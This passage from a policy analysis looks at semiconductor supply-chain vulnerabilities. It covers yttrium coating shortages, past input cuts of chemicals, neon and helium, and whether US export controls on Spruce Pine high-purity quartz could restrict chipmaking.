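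How much Japan has left is disputed. Japanese officials and trading executives warned that shortages could disrupt car, defence and chip production within months, according to an October *Financial Times* report relayed in EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japan's economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, denied it. Officials seeking American help in persuading Beijing had reason to stress the danger, and the minister had reason to reassure the public. Japan keeps the size of its rare-metal reserves secret, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

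A long shortage in Japan could spread to Taiwan. Reuters' *Taiwan sees no significant impact on chip sector from China rare earths* (2025) reports that Taiwan's economy ministry expected little harm because the island gets its rare-earth products mainly from Europe, the United States and Japan. But the United States had already lost most of its Chinese yttrium by then, and Japan has since lost nearly all of its yttrium from China.

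Taiwanese fabs might be able to buy coating powder directly from China. 王 reports that some processed materials, including certain thermal-spray powders, don't need a licence even though the yttrium oxide in them does. Chinese companies are developing powders and coatings for etching machines, but toolmakers would first have to test and approve them. If they approved them, China's restriction would take business from Mitsui Kinzoku without reducing the supply of chips. It would also leave the fabs more dependent on China.

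### How a missing coating would show up

Kioxia could truthfully say that its production was continuing even if the shortage had begun to do damage. A fab that runs short of coated parts can keep running by first using up its spares, then leaving worn parts in the machine for longer or accepting parts with a thinner or less resistant coating. Each choice tends to shorten the life of parts or put more particles on the wafers.

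At first, shorter part life reduces output only slightly. Suppose an etching chamber normally runs for 1,000 hours between part changes, and each change takes 24 hours, so the chamber is available 97.7% of the time. If a poorer coating lasts only 500 hours, availability falls to 95.4%, but the fab needs about twice as many parts. Using a worse coating to save yttrium could therefore increase the amount used.

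Extra particles reduce the yield, the share of chips that work. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and any defect ruins a chip, so

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

where *Y* is the yield, *A* the area of the chip in square centimetres and *D* the number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose worn coatings raise *D* from 0.10 to 0.12. For a phone processor of 1 square centimetre, the yield falls from 90.5% to 88.7%, so the fab gets 2% fewer working chips. For an AI processor of 8 square centimetres, it falls from 44.9% to 38.3%, a loss of 15%. The real difference would be smaller, because manufacturers can switch off a faulty section of a large AI processor and sell the rest. Still, a yttrium shortage could hurt AI processors more than phone chips well before any fab stopped.

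Engineers could detect this early from the fab's own records of how many hours each chamber runs between part changes, how many particles land on test wafers, and how many spare parts remain. TSMC's *A Responsible Purchaser* describes checks on cleaned spare parts for particles, surface roughness and correct dimensions, which would help detect poor coatings. Overall yield is a less reliable sign because it usually improves as a new manufacturing process matures, which could hide the damage. A better test would compare chambers with new and worn coatings in the same fab and analyse the particles for yttrium.

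Chipmakers rarely publish such data. Outsiders can watch delivery times for coated parts and new tools, but those also lengthen when AI companies order more chips. If deliveries of etching parts slowed much more than deliveries of parts that need no yttrium, the coating shortage would be a more likely cause than AI demand.

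## Whether chip factories stop when an input is lost: 2019, 2022 and 2026

Japan's yttrium shortage has not stopped a fab so far, but it is less than a year old. Three other supply interruptions affected materials that fabs use every day. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of three chemicals to South Korea. In 2022, Russia's invasion of Ukraine halted about half the world's production of neon for chipmaking. In 2026, the war between Iran and the United States and Israel cut off helium supplies from Qatar. No major chipmaker reported that any of these three interruptions stopped a fab.

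| | Japanese chemicals, 2019 | Ukrainian neon, 2022 | Qatari helium, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply at risk | 92% of South Korea's imported photoresist and 44% of its imported hydrogen fluoride | About half of the world's neon for chipmaking | About 30% of the world's helium |
| Warning | Three days | Weeks, and a price shock in 2014 | Days |
| Buyers' stocks | Weeks to a few months | Weeks to a few months | Six weeks to six months |
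| Substitutes | Other refiners; a photoresist plant in Belgium | No other gas, but other producers and recycling | No other gas for most uses, but American helium and recycling |
| Chip market | Slump in memory chips | Shortage, then a slump | AI boom |
| Effect on chip output | No reported stoppage | No reported stoppage | No reported stoppage by November |

### Japan's controls and Ukrainian neon

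On 1 July 2019, during a dispute over Korean court rulings on wartime forced labour, Japan announced that exporters would need a licence for each shipment of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers, and photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, to form the circuit pattern. Fluorinated polyimide is used mainly in flexible screens.

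Japan's hydrogen fluoride shipments to South Korea fell to zero in August, but officials soon approved some licences, and Korean chipmakers began buying much of their supply from other refiners. The photoresist rule covered only the type used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which Samsung had just begun to use. A Belgian joint venture of the Japanese company JSR reportedly supplied some of this photoresist. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023.

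Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped purifying neon for lithography lasers when Russia invaded in February 2022, and prices rose several-fold. But neon had become scarce after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so chipmakers had already found other suppliers and learned to use less. After the 2022 invasion, producers in China and South Korea raised their output.

Weak demand helped in the first two cases. Memory makers had unsold chips in 2019, and orders for phone and computer chips fell later in 2022. But in 2026, AI companies were buying nearly all the memory and advanced processors that fabs could make, so a fab that lost a week's output would have struggled to make it up. The 2026 helium case is therefore the most useful of the three for judging the effect on AI.

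### What fabs use helium for, and why it is hard to store

An etching machine works in a near-vacuum, and the wafer touches the plate beneath it only at scattered points, so its heat has almost no way to escape. TrendForce's *Under Qatar’s Shadow* (2026) explains that helium flowing into the gap carries the heat to the plate and keeps the wafer from overheating or warping. Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and doesn't react with anything in the chamber. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better but does react. Neon is inert, but a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said it might cost 10,000 times as much as helium.

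Fabs also use helium to carry reactive gases into the chambers where they deposit thin films, and to find leaks, because helium atoms slip through holes too small for other gases. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that most hard drives of 10 terabytes or more contain helium, which reduces drag on the spinning discs. A shortage could therefore affect data centres without slowing a fab.

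Exporters ship helium as a liquid because the gas takes up more than 700 times as much room. Helium becomes liquid only at about −269°C. Some heat always leaks into the container, so the liquid gradually boils until a safety valve has to release the gas. Suppliers usually have about 45 days to deliver the helium. *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (Kara, 2026), a British think tank's forecast, concludes that nobody can stockpile helium on a large scale.

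That is true of the liquid, but companies can store helium as a gas in underground salt caverns. Petroni and Orru report in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that the gas company Linde opened one in Texas in 2025 with room for over 3 billion cubic feet, or 85 million cubic metres. If full, it would hold about 45% of a year's world production. Chipmakers use about a quarter of the world's helium, so a full cavern could supply them all for more than a year and a half.

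The few large helium caverns are in Texas, Germany and Russia, so Asian fabs can use that helium only if containers are available to ship it. About 200 containers, worth around $1 million each, were stuck near the Gulf in the spring, according to *Taiwan's chip sector calls for strategic helium stockpiles* (Bruyas, 2026). A typical container holds the equivalent of about 30,000 cubic metres of gas, so 200 could carry slightly more than a month of Qatar's output.

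### The attacks on Ras Laffan

Qatar recovers its helium at Ras Laffan, an industrial city north of Doha, while turning natural gas into liquefied natural gas (LNG) for export. Drones launched from Iran attacked Qatari energy sites on 2 March 2026, days after the war began. The state company QatarEnergy stopped producing LNG and "associated products" the same day, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware dates the first strike to 28 February, but the company and the Qatari defence ministry announced the attacks on 2 March. Arab News' *QatarEnergy announces force majeure following Iran attacks* (2026) reports that QatarEnergy declared force majeure on 4 March, meaning that events beyond its control prevented it from meeting its contracts.

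Missile strikes on 18 and 19 March caused the lasting damage, hitting two LNG production units that QatarEnergy expected to take three to five years to repair. The Peninsula's *Missile attacks cause estimated loss of $20 billion in annual revenue* (2026) reports the company's estimate that about 310 million cubic feet of helium a year was lost with them, or 14% of Qatar's helium exports. That is about 9 million cubic metres, less than 5% of world production. The rest of Qatar's helium was unavailable because the plant had shut down and ships could not safely leave through the Strait of Hormuz, so the repair time is a poor guide to how long most of the helium would be unavailable.

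Shipping recovered slowly. Traffic through the strait began to resume in June after the United States and Iran reached a deal, according to GIIGNL's *Qatar expects LNG exports to normalize within weeks* (2026). Then an attack on a Qatari tanker in early July stopped LNG shipments for more than three weeks, Stapczynski (2026) reported for Bloomberg. In September QatarEnergy was still producing very little LNG, its chief executive said in Asian Oil and Gas' *QatarEnergy's LNG Expansion Faces Delays from Hormuz Crisis* (2026).

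By late November, Qatar's LNG exports were back to about half their pre-war level (Abdulhameed, 2026, *Qatar’s LNG exports hit highest level since start of Middle East war*). On 5 December, Cabral (2026) reported in *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* that the damaged units should restart by mid-2029. Helium output has probably risen along with LNG, but it is unclear how much of it has reached buyers. In early November, Marketplace still described Qatar's entire share of the world's helium supply as cut off.

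### How much Taiwan and South Korea depended on Qatar

South Korea got 64.7% of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025, according to Korea International Trade Association data cited in EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*. Estimates for Taiwan differ widely. In March TrendForce cited a figure of about 30% and concluded that Taiwan was much safer than South Korea.

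Later estimates reverse that order. Barclays calculated that Taiwan got 69% of its helium from Gulf states in 2024, according to Industrial Info's *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts*. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Qatar supplied nearly 88% of Taiwan's rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. That category includes other gases, so the share for helium alone may differ. Barclays' figure for South Korea, 55% from the whole Gulf, is also hard to reconcile with 64.7% from Qatar alone. Still, the two higher figures for Taiwan are much closer to each other than to 30%. Taiwan, which makes most AI processors, probably entered the war at least as dependent on Qatar as South Korea, which makes most high-bandwidth memory.

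### What analysts predicted and what chipmakers reported

The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth warned on 4 March that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move equipment and requalify suppliers, which could take months. EMSNow's headline made the two weeks sound like a deadline for the chip industry. Tom's Hardware described fabs as "weeks away from feeling it". By June, Kara thought East Asian fabs had nearly used up their buffers, and expected a memory shortage to limit the supply of AI accelerators within a year. Intel's chief executive gave a similar warning that month, according to *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (Zafar, 2026).

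In *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, a March note for the research firm TechInsights, Hutcheson (2026) expected almost no effect. He looked at nine earlier disasters that had struck the chip industry's suppliers and found that, over the following twelve months, chip sales averaged slightly more than their five-year moving average. His method would miss some lasting damage, because the moving average includes sales from after each disaster and would fall with them. It should still reveal a sudden collapse, and he found none.

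Taiwan's chip industry association said in April that its members had begun to face shortages by the third week of the war. TSMC, where the association's chairman is a senior vice president, told investors that it expected no near-term impact. Both statements could be true if the shortages were at smaller firms. The association was also asking the government to build a helium reserve, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

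This had little visible effect on chip production. In May, *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or output after ten weeks. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries expected supply costs to take about half a percentage point off its profit margin each quarter. In June, TSMC again expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics told Petroni and Orru that their operations had not suffered. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruptions at the end of July.

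The evidence from November is thinner. Marketplace quotes a chemistry professor who had heard of no plant shutdowns, but the American chip industry's trade association did not respond to Marketplace's questions. Polar Semiconductor, a small chipmaker in Minnesota, said one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. A fab that stopped for weeks would be hard to hide, especially with AI companies waiting for its chips, but a small loss of output could easily have gone unnoticed. Part of Kara's forecast runs to mid-2027, so it may still prove right.

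The helium shortage's effect on hard drives is less certain. Kara attributes price rises of 20% to 50% for large drives to the shortage. But Western Digital had sold all its 2026 production before the war, and drive prices had been rising since September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. AI demand may account for most of the increase.

### Why the fabs kept running

Helium stocks covered the first few months. One consultant told the *New York Times* that chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply, but many had more. TrendForce reports that TSMC had over two months' worth. A helium supplier told Reuters (via Deccan Herald) that Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months' worth at the end of March. Liquid helium would not keep that long, so these figures presumably include compressed gas or gas that suppliers held for them elsewhere. Even a six-month stock would have run out by the end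 of September without new deliveries, so stocks alone can't explain why fabs were still running in November.

Recycling reduced how much helium some fabs needed to buy. TSMC recovers 80 to 90% of the helium it uses, according to Hutcheson. A fab that improves its recovery from 80% to 90% halves its purchases, from 20% of its use to 10%. The economy ministry told Taiwan News that most of the helium used in Taiwan is recycled, so Taiwan's high dependence on Qatar was less dangerous than it seems. If a Taiwanese fab recovered 85% of its helium and got 88% of the rest from Qatar, it would lose about 13% of its total supply without Qatar.

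Samsung had made less progress with recycling. In 2025 it installed its system on selected production lines, saving about 4.7 tonnes of helium a year. TrendForce reports a projection that extending the system to every line would cut the company's helium use by only 18.6%. Samsung therefore depended more than TSMC on finding new helium.

Chipmakers could outbid other buyers for helium because it is a very small part of a chip's cost, and an idle fab loses far more than the gas is worth. Spot prices doubled early in the war, and DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reports that Japan's largest gas supplier raised its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July. Chipmakers paid the higher prices, and many also had long-term contracts. Distributors usually give chipmakers and hospitals priority in a shortage, so other customers bore most of the shortfall. The American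 distributor Airgas, for example, cut deliveries to some customers by half.

A helium surplus before the war also helped. Bruyas reports that Kornbluth put the net world shortage at about 15% after allowing for that surplus. If chipmakers use 25% of the world's helium and got everything they wanted, other buyers would have had to give up 20% of theirs (15 ÷ 75).

Much of the replacement gas came from the United States, which took Qatar's place as the dominant supplier. Japan's helium imports from Qatar fell by 81% in March from a year earlier, but its total imports rose by 39% because of American deliveries, according to The Edge Singapore. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) found in customs data that by July American suppliers were the largest source of helium and similar gases for all three, which are the big Asian chipmaking economies outside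 China.

### How governments responded

Some governments responded by restricting helium exports. Russia imposed temporary controls in April. On 10 July China temporarily banned exports, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*. QFC's *Helium under pressure* reports that China imports more than half of its helium from Qatar, so the ban seems to have been meant to protect Chinese buyers rather than to put pressure on anyone. Such a ban still takes gas away from foreign buyers, and Euronews' *US designates helium as critical material as Europe faces supply squeeze* (2026) lists the Russian and Chinese restrictions, along with the war, among the causes of Europe's shortage.

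The United States named helium a critical material on 23 October. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that the designation makes more federal financing available to helium producers and commits the government to closer monitoring. It does not restrict exports, and it won't increase helium production quickly. The government had sold the last of its helium reserve system only in 2024, and the USGS had dropped helium from its list of critical minerals because it considered the domestic supply secure.

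### How far these cases predict a deliberate cut

Chipmakers could buy their way out of the helium shortage because most helium goes to other users. Let *c* be chipmakers' share of normal demand and *L* the share of world supply that disappears. If they outbid everyone else, they run short only when *L* is greater than 1 − *c*, and the share of their needs that they cannot meet is then

(*L* − (1 − *c*)) ÷ *c*

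For helium *c* is about 0.25, which gives the following results if there are no stocks and nobody finds new supply:

| World supply lost | Loss to other users | Loss to chipmakers |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | None |
| 30% | 40% | None |
| 75% | 100% | None |
| 90% | 100% | 60% |
| 99% | 100% | 96% |

Real chipmakers would run short before the loss reached 75%, because hospitals would keep some helium for their scanners and some buyers have contracts. But a 30% loss is so far below that point that fabs would probably have coped even with smaller stocks. Coping in 2026 doesn't show that they could cope with losing 99% of an input, because partial and near-total cuts have very different effects, as in the production-function example.

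The electronics industry as a whole could not make up for a gallium shortage like this by outbidding other industries, because it already accounts for 99% of American consumption, according to Schnebele's figures.

A war also doesn't disrupt replacement suppliers that are far enough away. Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz, but it could not stop helium from leaving Texas. China has more ways to block replacements. With gallium, it banned resale to American buyers, cut off Japan's refiners for months and restricted exports of extraction technology. As with the war, nobody was trying to stop buyers from finding other sources when a hurricane closed North Carolina's quartz mines in 2024.

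Japan's controls in 2019 were the only deliberate restriction of the three, but they are weak evidence of what a determined embargo would do. Japan kept approving licences, and Japanese companies helped South Korea adjust by supplying it from plants abroad. A government that wanted Korean fabs to stop would have refused the licences and pressed JSR to limit sales from Belgium.

In other ways, a deliberate cut in supply may do less harm than one caused by war. Licensing often gives buyers warning. For gallium, sixteen months passed between the first licence requirement and the ban on sales to the United States. Exporters who lose money have a reason to evade the rules. A government can also restore supply as soon as it gets what it wants, whereas Qatar could not resume normal exports even though it wanted to.

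The shift to American helium could make the next shortage worse. The United States and Qatar together produced 76% of the world's helium in 2025. If the United States withheld its helium while much of Qatar's was still unavailable, Asian fabs would come much closer to losing nearly all their supply than they did in 2026.

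## High-purity quartz and whether the United States could restrict it

Besides helium, the United States could withhold high-purity quartz, which wafer makers use for the crucibles in which they grow silicon crystals. Much of the best quartz comes from two mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Some American writers see the mines as a counterweight to China's hold on rare earths. An article from the American Ceramic Society predicts that if Spruce Pine stopped shipping, advanced chip production would halt worldwide within months. Whether that would happen depends on how much quartz chipmakers use, how much they have stored, and whether they could use a substitute.

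### Growing a crystal in a crucible

Nearly all chip wafers come from crystals grown by the Czochralski process. A wafer maker fills a quartz crucible with chunks of purified silicon, sets it in a graphite holder inside a furnace, and heats it until the silicon melts, at about 1,414°C. A machine lowers a small seed crystal until it touches the melt, then slowly raises and turns it. Silicon freezes onto the seed in the same atomic arrangement, so the whole ingot becomes a single crystal. An ingot for the largest wafers is 300 millimetres across and more than a metre long, and takes days to grow.

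The crucible slowly dissolves into the melt during those days, and its impurities dissolve with it. Iron in the finished wafer makes transistors leak current, and sodium can drift through their insulation. Most metals tend to stay in the liquid, so the crystal takes up very little of them at first, but they become more concentrated as the melt shrinks. When nine-tenths of the silicon has solidified, the remaining liquid holds almost all of these metals, at about ten times their original concentration.

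Gas bubbles in the crucible wall can also damage the crystal. They expand as the quartz softens, and if the molten silicon dissolves the quartz covering a bubble, the bubble can burst and release a flake of quartz. A flake that reaches the growing crystal disturbs the rows of atoms around it, and the fault spreads into the silicon that freezes afterwards. The wafer maker then has to remelt the crystal or scrap part of it, so crucible makers keep the inner wall as free of bubbles as they can.

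A crucible usually survives only one heating because it cracks as it cools. Michigan Public's *A tiny town just got slammed by Helene* (2024) reports that wafer makers can often use a crucible only once, while the magazine Mother Jones says one lasts a few weeks. Both can be true because a maker can refill a hot crucible and pull several ingots from it. Xiao's *Price of high-purity quartz sand plummets* reports that solar manufacturers replace theirs after about 350 hours, or 15 days.

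### How little quartz a chip needs

A 300-millimetre wafer is 0.775 millimetres thick. With the silicon lost in slicing and polishing, each wafer uses about 1 millimetre of crystal, which weighs about 165 grams. Suppose a crucible holds 300 kilograms of silicon and 70% of that becomes usable crystal:

(300 × 0.7) ÷ 0.165 ≈ 1,270 wafers

If the empty crucible weighs 60 kilograms, making each wafer uses up about 47 grams of quartz. The crucible's capacity and weight are assumptions, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

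Wafer makers sold 12,973 million square inches of chip wafers for $11.4 billion in 2025, according to the industry association SEMI (2026). That is equivalent to about 118 million 300-millimetre wafers at an average of $96 each. Growing them would take about 93,000 crucibles, made from about 5,600 tonnes of quartz. Goodin puts the most expensive high-purity quartz at $12,000 a tonne in 2025, so the quartz in the crucibles adds less than 60 cents to the cost of a wafer.

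AI chips need only a small fraction of this quartz. If each wafer yields 60 large processors, as in the earlier example of a large fab, one crucible supports about 76,000 processors. A million AI processors would need about 13 crucibles, which together weigh less than a tonne. Memory and other chips need wafers too, but even ten times as much quartz would fit on one lorry. Quartz, unlike liquid helium, keeps indefinitely, so a government that expected a cutoff could store enough for years of AI chips in a modest warehouse.

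### Where the 70 to 90% figure comes from

Spruce Pine is usually said to supply 70 to 90% of the world's high-purity quartz or, in some versions, of the quartz used for crucibles. The American Ceramic Society repeats the range without a source, and Mother Jones attributes 70% to "some estimates". *China Announces Quartz Discovery Vital to Chips to Rival US Mine*, a Bloomberg story on Energy Connects, puts the share at more than 80%. The range therefore seems to be a collection of private estimates.

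The best-documented of these comes from the energy consultancy BloombergNEF. It estimates that Spruce Pine supplies more than 80% of the ultra-pure sand for solar and chip crucibles, optics and lighting, according to Worth's *The Solar Supply Chain Runs Through This Flooded North Carolina Town*. But the tonnages behind such a share are hard to reconcile:

| Estimate | Tonnes a year | What it covers |
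|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, in Worth | About 20,000 (2023) | Spruce Pine's output of high-purity sand |
| SMM | Nearly 40,000 (reported in 2025) | American sand for the inner layer of Chinese crucibles |
| Chen and colleagues | 65,000 (2023) | Solar demand for high-purity quartz |
| Goodin | 100,000 (2025) | All American quartz with under 100 parts per million of impurities |

The second figure comes from SMM's *US Trade War Impact on Domestic High-Purity Quartz Sand Market* (2025), and the third from the commodity research firm CRU. CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*, by Chen, Thomas and Johnson, counts only quartz that is at least 99.995% pure. Goodin rounds American output to the nearest 100,000 tonnes to protect the companies' data, so actual output could be anywhere from 50,000 to 150,000 tonnes.

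If solar firms needed 65,000 tonnes in 2023, 20,000 tonnes from Spruce Pine would have met less than a third of their demand, and 40,000 tonnes about 60%. Chen and colleagues also attribute about 85% of that year's shipments to the two Spruce Pine producers and China's Pacific Quartz combined, so the American mines alone must have supplied less than 85%.

The high shares probably describe only the purest grades. A solar crucible has three layers of sand, and only the inner one touches the molten silicon. Worth reports that Spruce Pine provides nearly all the sand for that layer. Chen and colleagues write that only the two companies there can produce premium grades economically at scale. A share of 80% or more is believable for inner-layer sand but probably too high for high-purity quartz as a whole.

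Solar demand also drives the price. BloombergNEF estimates that 80% of the high-purity quartz used in China goes into solar applications. Inner-layer sand became so scarce during the solar boom that it cost 415,000 yuan (about $58,000) a tonne at the start of 2024. The price fell to 70,000 yuan within months as the industry slumped. According to figures cited by Xiao, sand makes up about 8% of a solar wafer's non-silicon cost. It makes up less than 1% of a chip wafer's selling price, so chip wafer makers could outbid solar firms in a shortage.

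By the rule used earlier for helium, users who take 20% of a material and can outbid everyone else run short only if more than 80% of the supply disappears. Losing Spruce Pine would bring the industry close to that point. The harder problem would be that most of the remaining sand is less pure.

### Other deposits and synthetic quartz

Goodin lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia as other producers. TechInsights' *Hurricane Helene Disrupts Access to the World’s most Critical Quartz Mine* considers deposits in Africa, Brazil and Russia, and finds that none matches Spruce Pine's purity and capacity. The best Spruce Pine products are more than 99.999% pure, with less than 10 parts per million of impurities.

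Factories can also make very pure silica from chemicals. Japan's Mitsubishi Chemical already makes this synthetic silica for the semiconductor industry, and BloombergNEF's lead solar analyst, Jenny Chase, says it would meet the standard for solar crucibles too. But the company told the news site Grist that it could not make enough for the solar industry and that its product was "considerably more expensive" than natural quartz.

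Another substitute is cultured quartz, which manufacturers grow as crystals for electronic timing devices. Goodin says it can replace high-purity quartz but rarely does because of its price. In 2025 it sold for about $200 a kilogram, about 17 times the price of the most expensive natural grade. A 60-kilogram crucible would need $12,000 of cultured quartz, adding roughly $9 to the cost of each wafer, or a tenth of the average wafer price. Chipmakers could bear such an increase, but solar firms could not do so for long.

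Too little cultured quartz is available to supply the whole chip industry. The United States imported only 70 tonnes in 2025, while making all chip crucibles takes an estimated 5,600 tonnes. Those 70 tonnes would cover much of what AI chips need, if crucible makers could turn the quartz into a product that wafer makers accept. China supplied 89% of American imports between 2021 and 2024, so it already has an industry producing one of the substitutes.

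### Hurricane Helene

The mines' owners, Belgium's Sibelco and Norway's The Quartz Corp, stopped work on 26 September 2024 as Hurricane Helene approached. More than 60 centimetres of rain fell on Spruce Pine. The flood cut off power and water and badly damaged the railway that carried quartz out of the valley. Hunterbrook's *We've Got a Lot of People Killed Here* found no production at either quarry on 2 October.

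Many people feared a long shortage. According to Fortune (2024), Ed Conway, a journalist whose book *Material World* had made the mines famous, wrote that replacing them would take months and possibly years. An industry expert in the book had said that contaminating the two mines could end world production of chips and solar panels "within six months", according to Hunterbrook.

The closure was much shorter than that. Sibelco restarted production and shipments on 10 October, two weeks after stopping, though not yet at full capacity. The Quartz Corp also found its plants largely intact, and said in an undated statement that it was gradually restarting and would be back to normal in "a matter of weeks".

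Customers had stocks to draw on in the meantime. The Quartz Corp (2024) purifies its quartz in Norway, where it had built up feedstock since the pandemic, and it also kept reserves of the finished product. Sibelco told Grist that the storm had not affected its finished stock. Neither company gave a tonnage, but Chen and colleagues conclude that stocks were sufficient and that the market had no acute problem. Solar demand had also been falling since the middle of the year, according to Sibelco (2025), so buyers were using less quartz than they had planned.

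Wafer shipments show no clear effect from the storm. They were 3,214 million square inches in the third quarter of 2024, which ended just after the storm, according to SEMI (2024). They fell by 1% in the fourth quarter and by another 9% in the first quarter of 2025, to 2,896 million. SEMI (2025) attributes the second fall mainly to the season and to customers' accumulated inventory, which is evidence against a shortage, although the timing fits one because a quartz shortage would take a few months to reach wafer customers. Shipments that quarter were still 2% higher than a year earlier, and over the rest of 2025 they averaged about 3,360 million square inches a quarter, more than before the storm.

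Helene is good evidence that the chip industry can survive a two-week closure followed by a gradual recovery. We can infer almost nothing from it about a year-long closure, because stocks never ran out and nobody had to find out whether sand from elsewhere was good enough.

### China's supply in 2025 and 2026

The tariff dispute of spring 2025 interrupted the trade that an American control would target. Sibelco (2025) reported "a disruption in exports of high purity quartz from the US to China" in the first half of the year. Prices of imported sand in China peaked at about 115,000 yuan a tonne, judging by SMM's *Slight Price Reduction in Imported High-Purity Quartz Sand, More Declines Expected* (2025). That was just over a quarter of the price at the start of 2024, when trade was open and solar firms badly needed sand. By mid-May the two countries had removed some of their tariffs, and SMM's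 *Spot Prices for Imported High-Purity Quartz Sand Decline Amid Tariff Adjustments* (2025) reported that the tension over supply was easing.

China still had about four months' supply of imported sand for solar crucibles in late June, according to SMM's *Normal production and delivery of imported high-purity quartz sand for PV crucibles* (2025). At 40,000 tonnes a year, that would be about 13,000 tonnes. If China reserved this stock for non-solar uses, which make up a fifth of demand, it would last twenty months, provided it was pure enough for chip crucibles.

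China has also been developing its own quartz. The South China Morning Post's *A rare form of quartz is key to Xinjiang’s solar boom* reports that in 2021 China produced only 15% of the high-purity sand its crucible makers needed. On 10 April 2025, during the tariff dispute, China's Ministry of Natural Resources recognised high-purity quartz as a separate type of mineral and announced deposits in Henan and Xinjiang. Goodin puts their reserves at more than 35 million tonnes, a huge amount for a market of tens of thousands of tonnes a year.

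Purity matters more than the size of the deposits. Chinese pilot plants reached 99.995 to 99.998% purity, according to Project Blue's *China strategically lists HPQ ore as 174th mineral resource type* (2025). That leaves 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, at least twice as much as in the best Spruce Pine sand. Yicai Global's *China Adds High-Purity Quartz to Nation’s List of Mineral Species, Boosting Self-Sufficiency* reports that some crucible makers have nevertheless tried Chinese sand successfully.

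By 2026 Chinese inner-layer sand had become an ordinary commercial product. SMM (2026), which bases its published price on three Chinese brands, listed it at 42,500 yuan ($6,215) a tonne on 6 May. Imported sand cost about $9,900 a tonne in December 2025, according to SMM (2025). Although the prices are five months apart, the gap suggests that buyers still considered the imported sand better. SMM's specification for the Chinese sand also allows up to 12 parts per million of aluminium, whereas Goodin gives a limit of 10 parts per million for all impurities combined in some ultra-high-purity products.

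Nearly all of this progress is in solar crucibles. None of these reports names a Chinese company that grows crystals for advanced chips in crucibles lined with domestic sand. The solar industry's switch would still help Chinese chipmakers, because using Chinese sand in solar crucibles leaves more imported sand for other uses. It is hard to tell from sales how far the switch has gone. Sibelco (2026) described the market for solar quartz as still challenging in the first half of 2026, but either Chinese competition or weak demand for solar panels could explain that.

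### What an American control would involve

The case for export controls is that the best grade of high-purity quartz comes from one American town, wafer makers take a long time to approve a new material, and most uses have no economical substitute. The United States could require export licences for quartz, as it does for advanced chips. The mines' foreign owners would have to comply because the mines are on American soil.

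Foreign ownership would still make a control harder to run. The Quartz Corp holds feedstock in Norway and purifies it there, so Washington would have to enforce its rules on quartz that had already left the United States, preferably with Norway's help. Both The Quartz Corp and Sibelco also have long-standing customers in Asia. Sibelco set out to double its capacity at Spruce Pine just before the solar market collapsed, so it has a strong reason to resist losing Chinese buyers. BRG writes that quartz has no "single government switch", pointing to this mixture of private operators, allied owners and foreign customers.

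American officials also don't know how much high-purity quartz goes to China. The customs codes that cover it also include ordinary silica sand and other quartz, and Goodin writes that nobody can reliably estimate the trade from them. A control could define the material by its purity instead, but customs officers can't tell 99.999% sand from 99.99% sand by sight. They would need laboratory tests or accurate paperwork.

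Most makers of quartz crucibles are in East Asia, and the largest makers of chip wafers are in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. If the United States stopped only direct sales of quartz sand to China, Chinese wafer makers could buy Japanese crucibles, and Chinese fabs could buy finished wafers from abroad. Preventing this would require allied governments to restrict their own companies' sales. Cutting off the allies would make no sense as AI policy, because the fabs that make American accelerators depend on wafers from those countries.

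Even with full allied support, a control on quartz would be a poor way to limit AI computing. On the estimate above, a million processors and their memory need less than 8 tonnes of quartz, about 0.02% of the 40,000 tonnes that SMM says China buys each year. Inspectors could stop nearly all of the trade and still miss enough for a large AI programme. The control would mainly hurt Chinese solar manufacturers, who have the most experience with domestic sand.

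The most developed American proposal is Bring's *Silicon Security*, a memo for the Bull Moose Project, a conservative policy group. The memo proposes that the government create separate trade codes for high-purity quartz and name it a critical material. Bring argues that officials need the resulting data before they try to use Spruce Pine against China. The United States does not appear to have restricted exports of the quartz by early December 2026, and in February Goodin was still working with trade codes that don't separate it from other materials.

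In 2024 a North Carolina Senate committee approved a narrower measure, a bill to stop China, Russia and other adversaries from owning quartz mines, according to Business North Carolina's *NC lawmakers discuss ban Russia/China ownership of quartz mines*. The bill would void any land transfer that broke the ban, but Chinese companies could still buy the quartz.

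## How quickly stockpiles, new plants and substitutes reduce the leverage

If the United States restricted quartz, China could draw on its stockpiles while it improved the quality of its own quartz sand. Buyers of gallium and rare earths outside China can similarly draw on stockpiles, buy from new producers and use less. China's leverage over them lasts until these measures together make up for the supply it withholds.

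### How long a stockpile lasts

Suppose a buyer's stock equals *S* days of normal use. The buyer saves a fraction *u* of that use and gets a fraction *a* from other suppliers. Then

days of cover = *S* / (1 − *u* − *a*)

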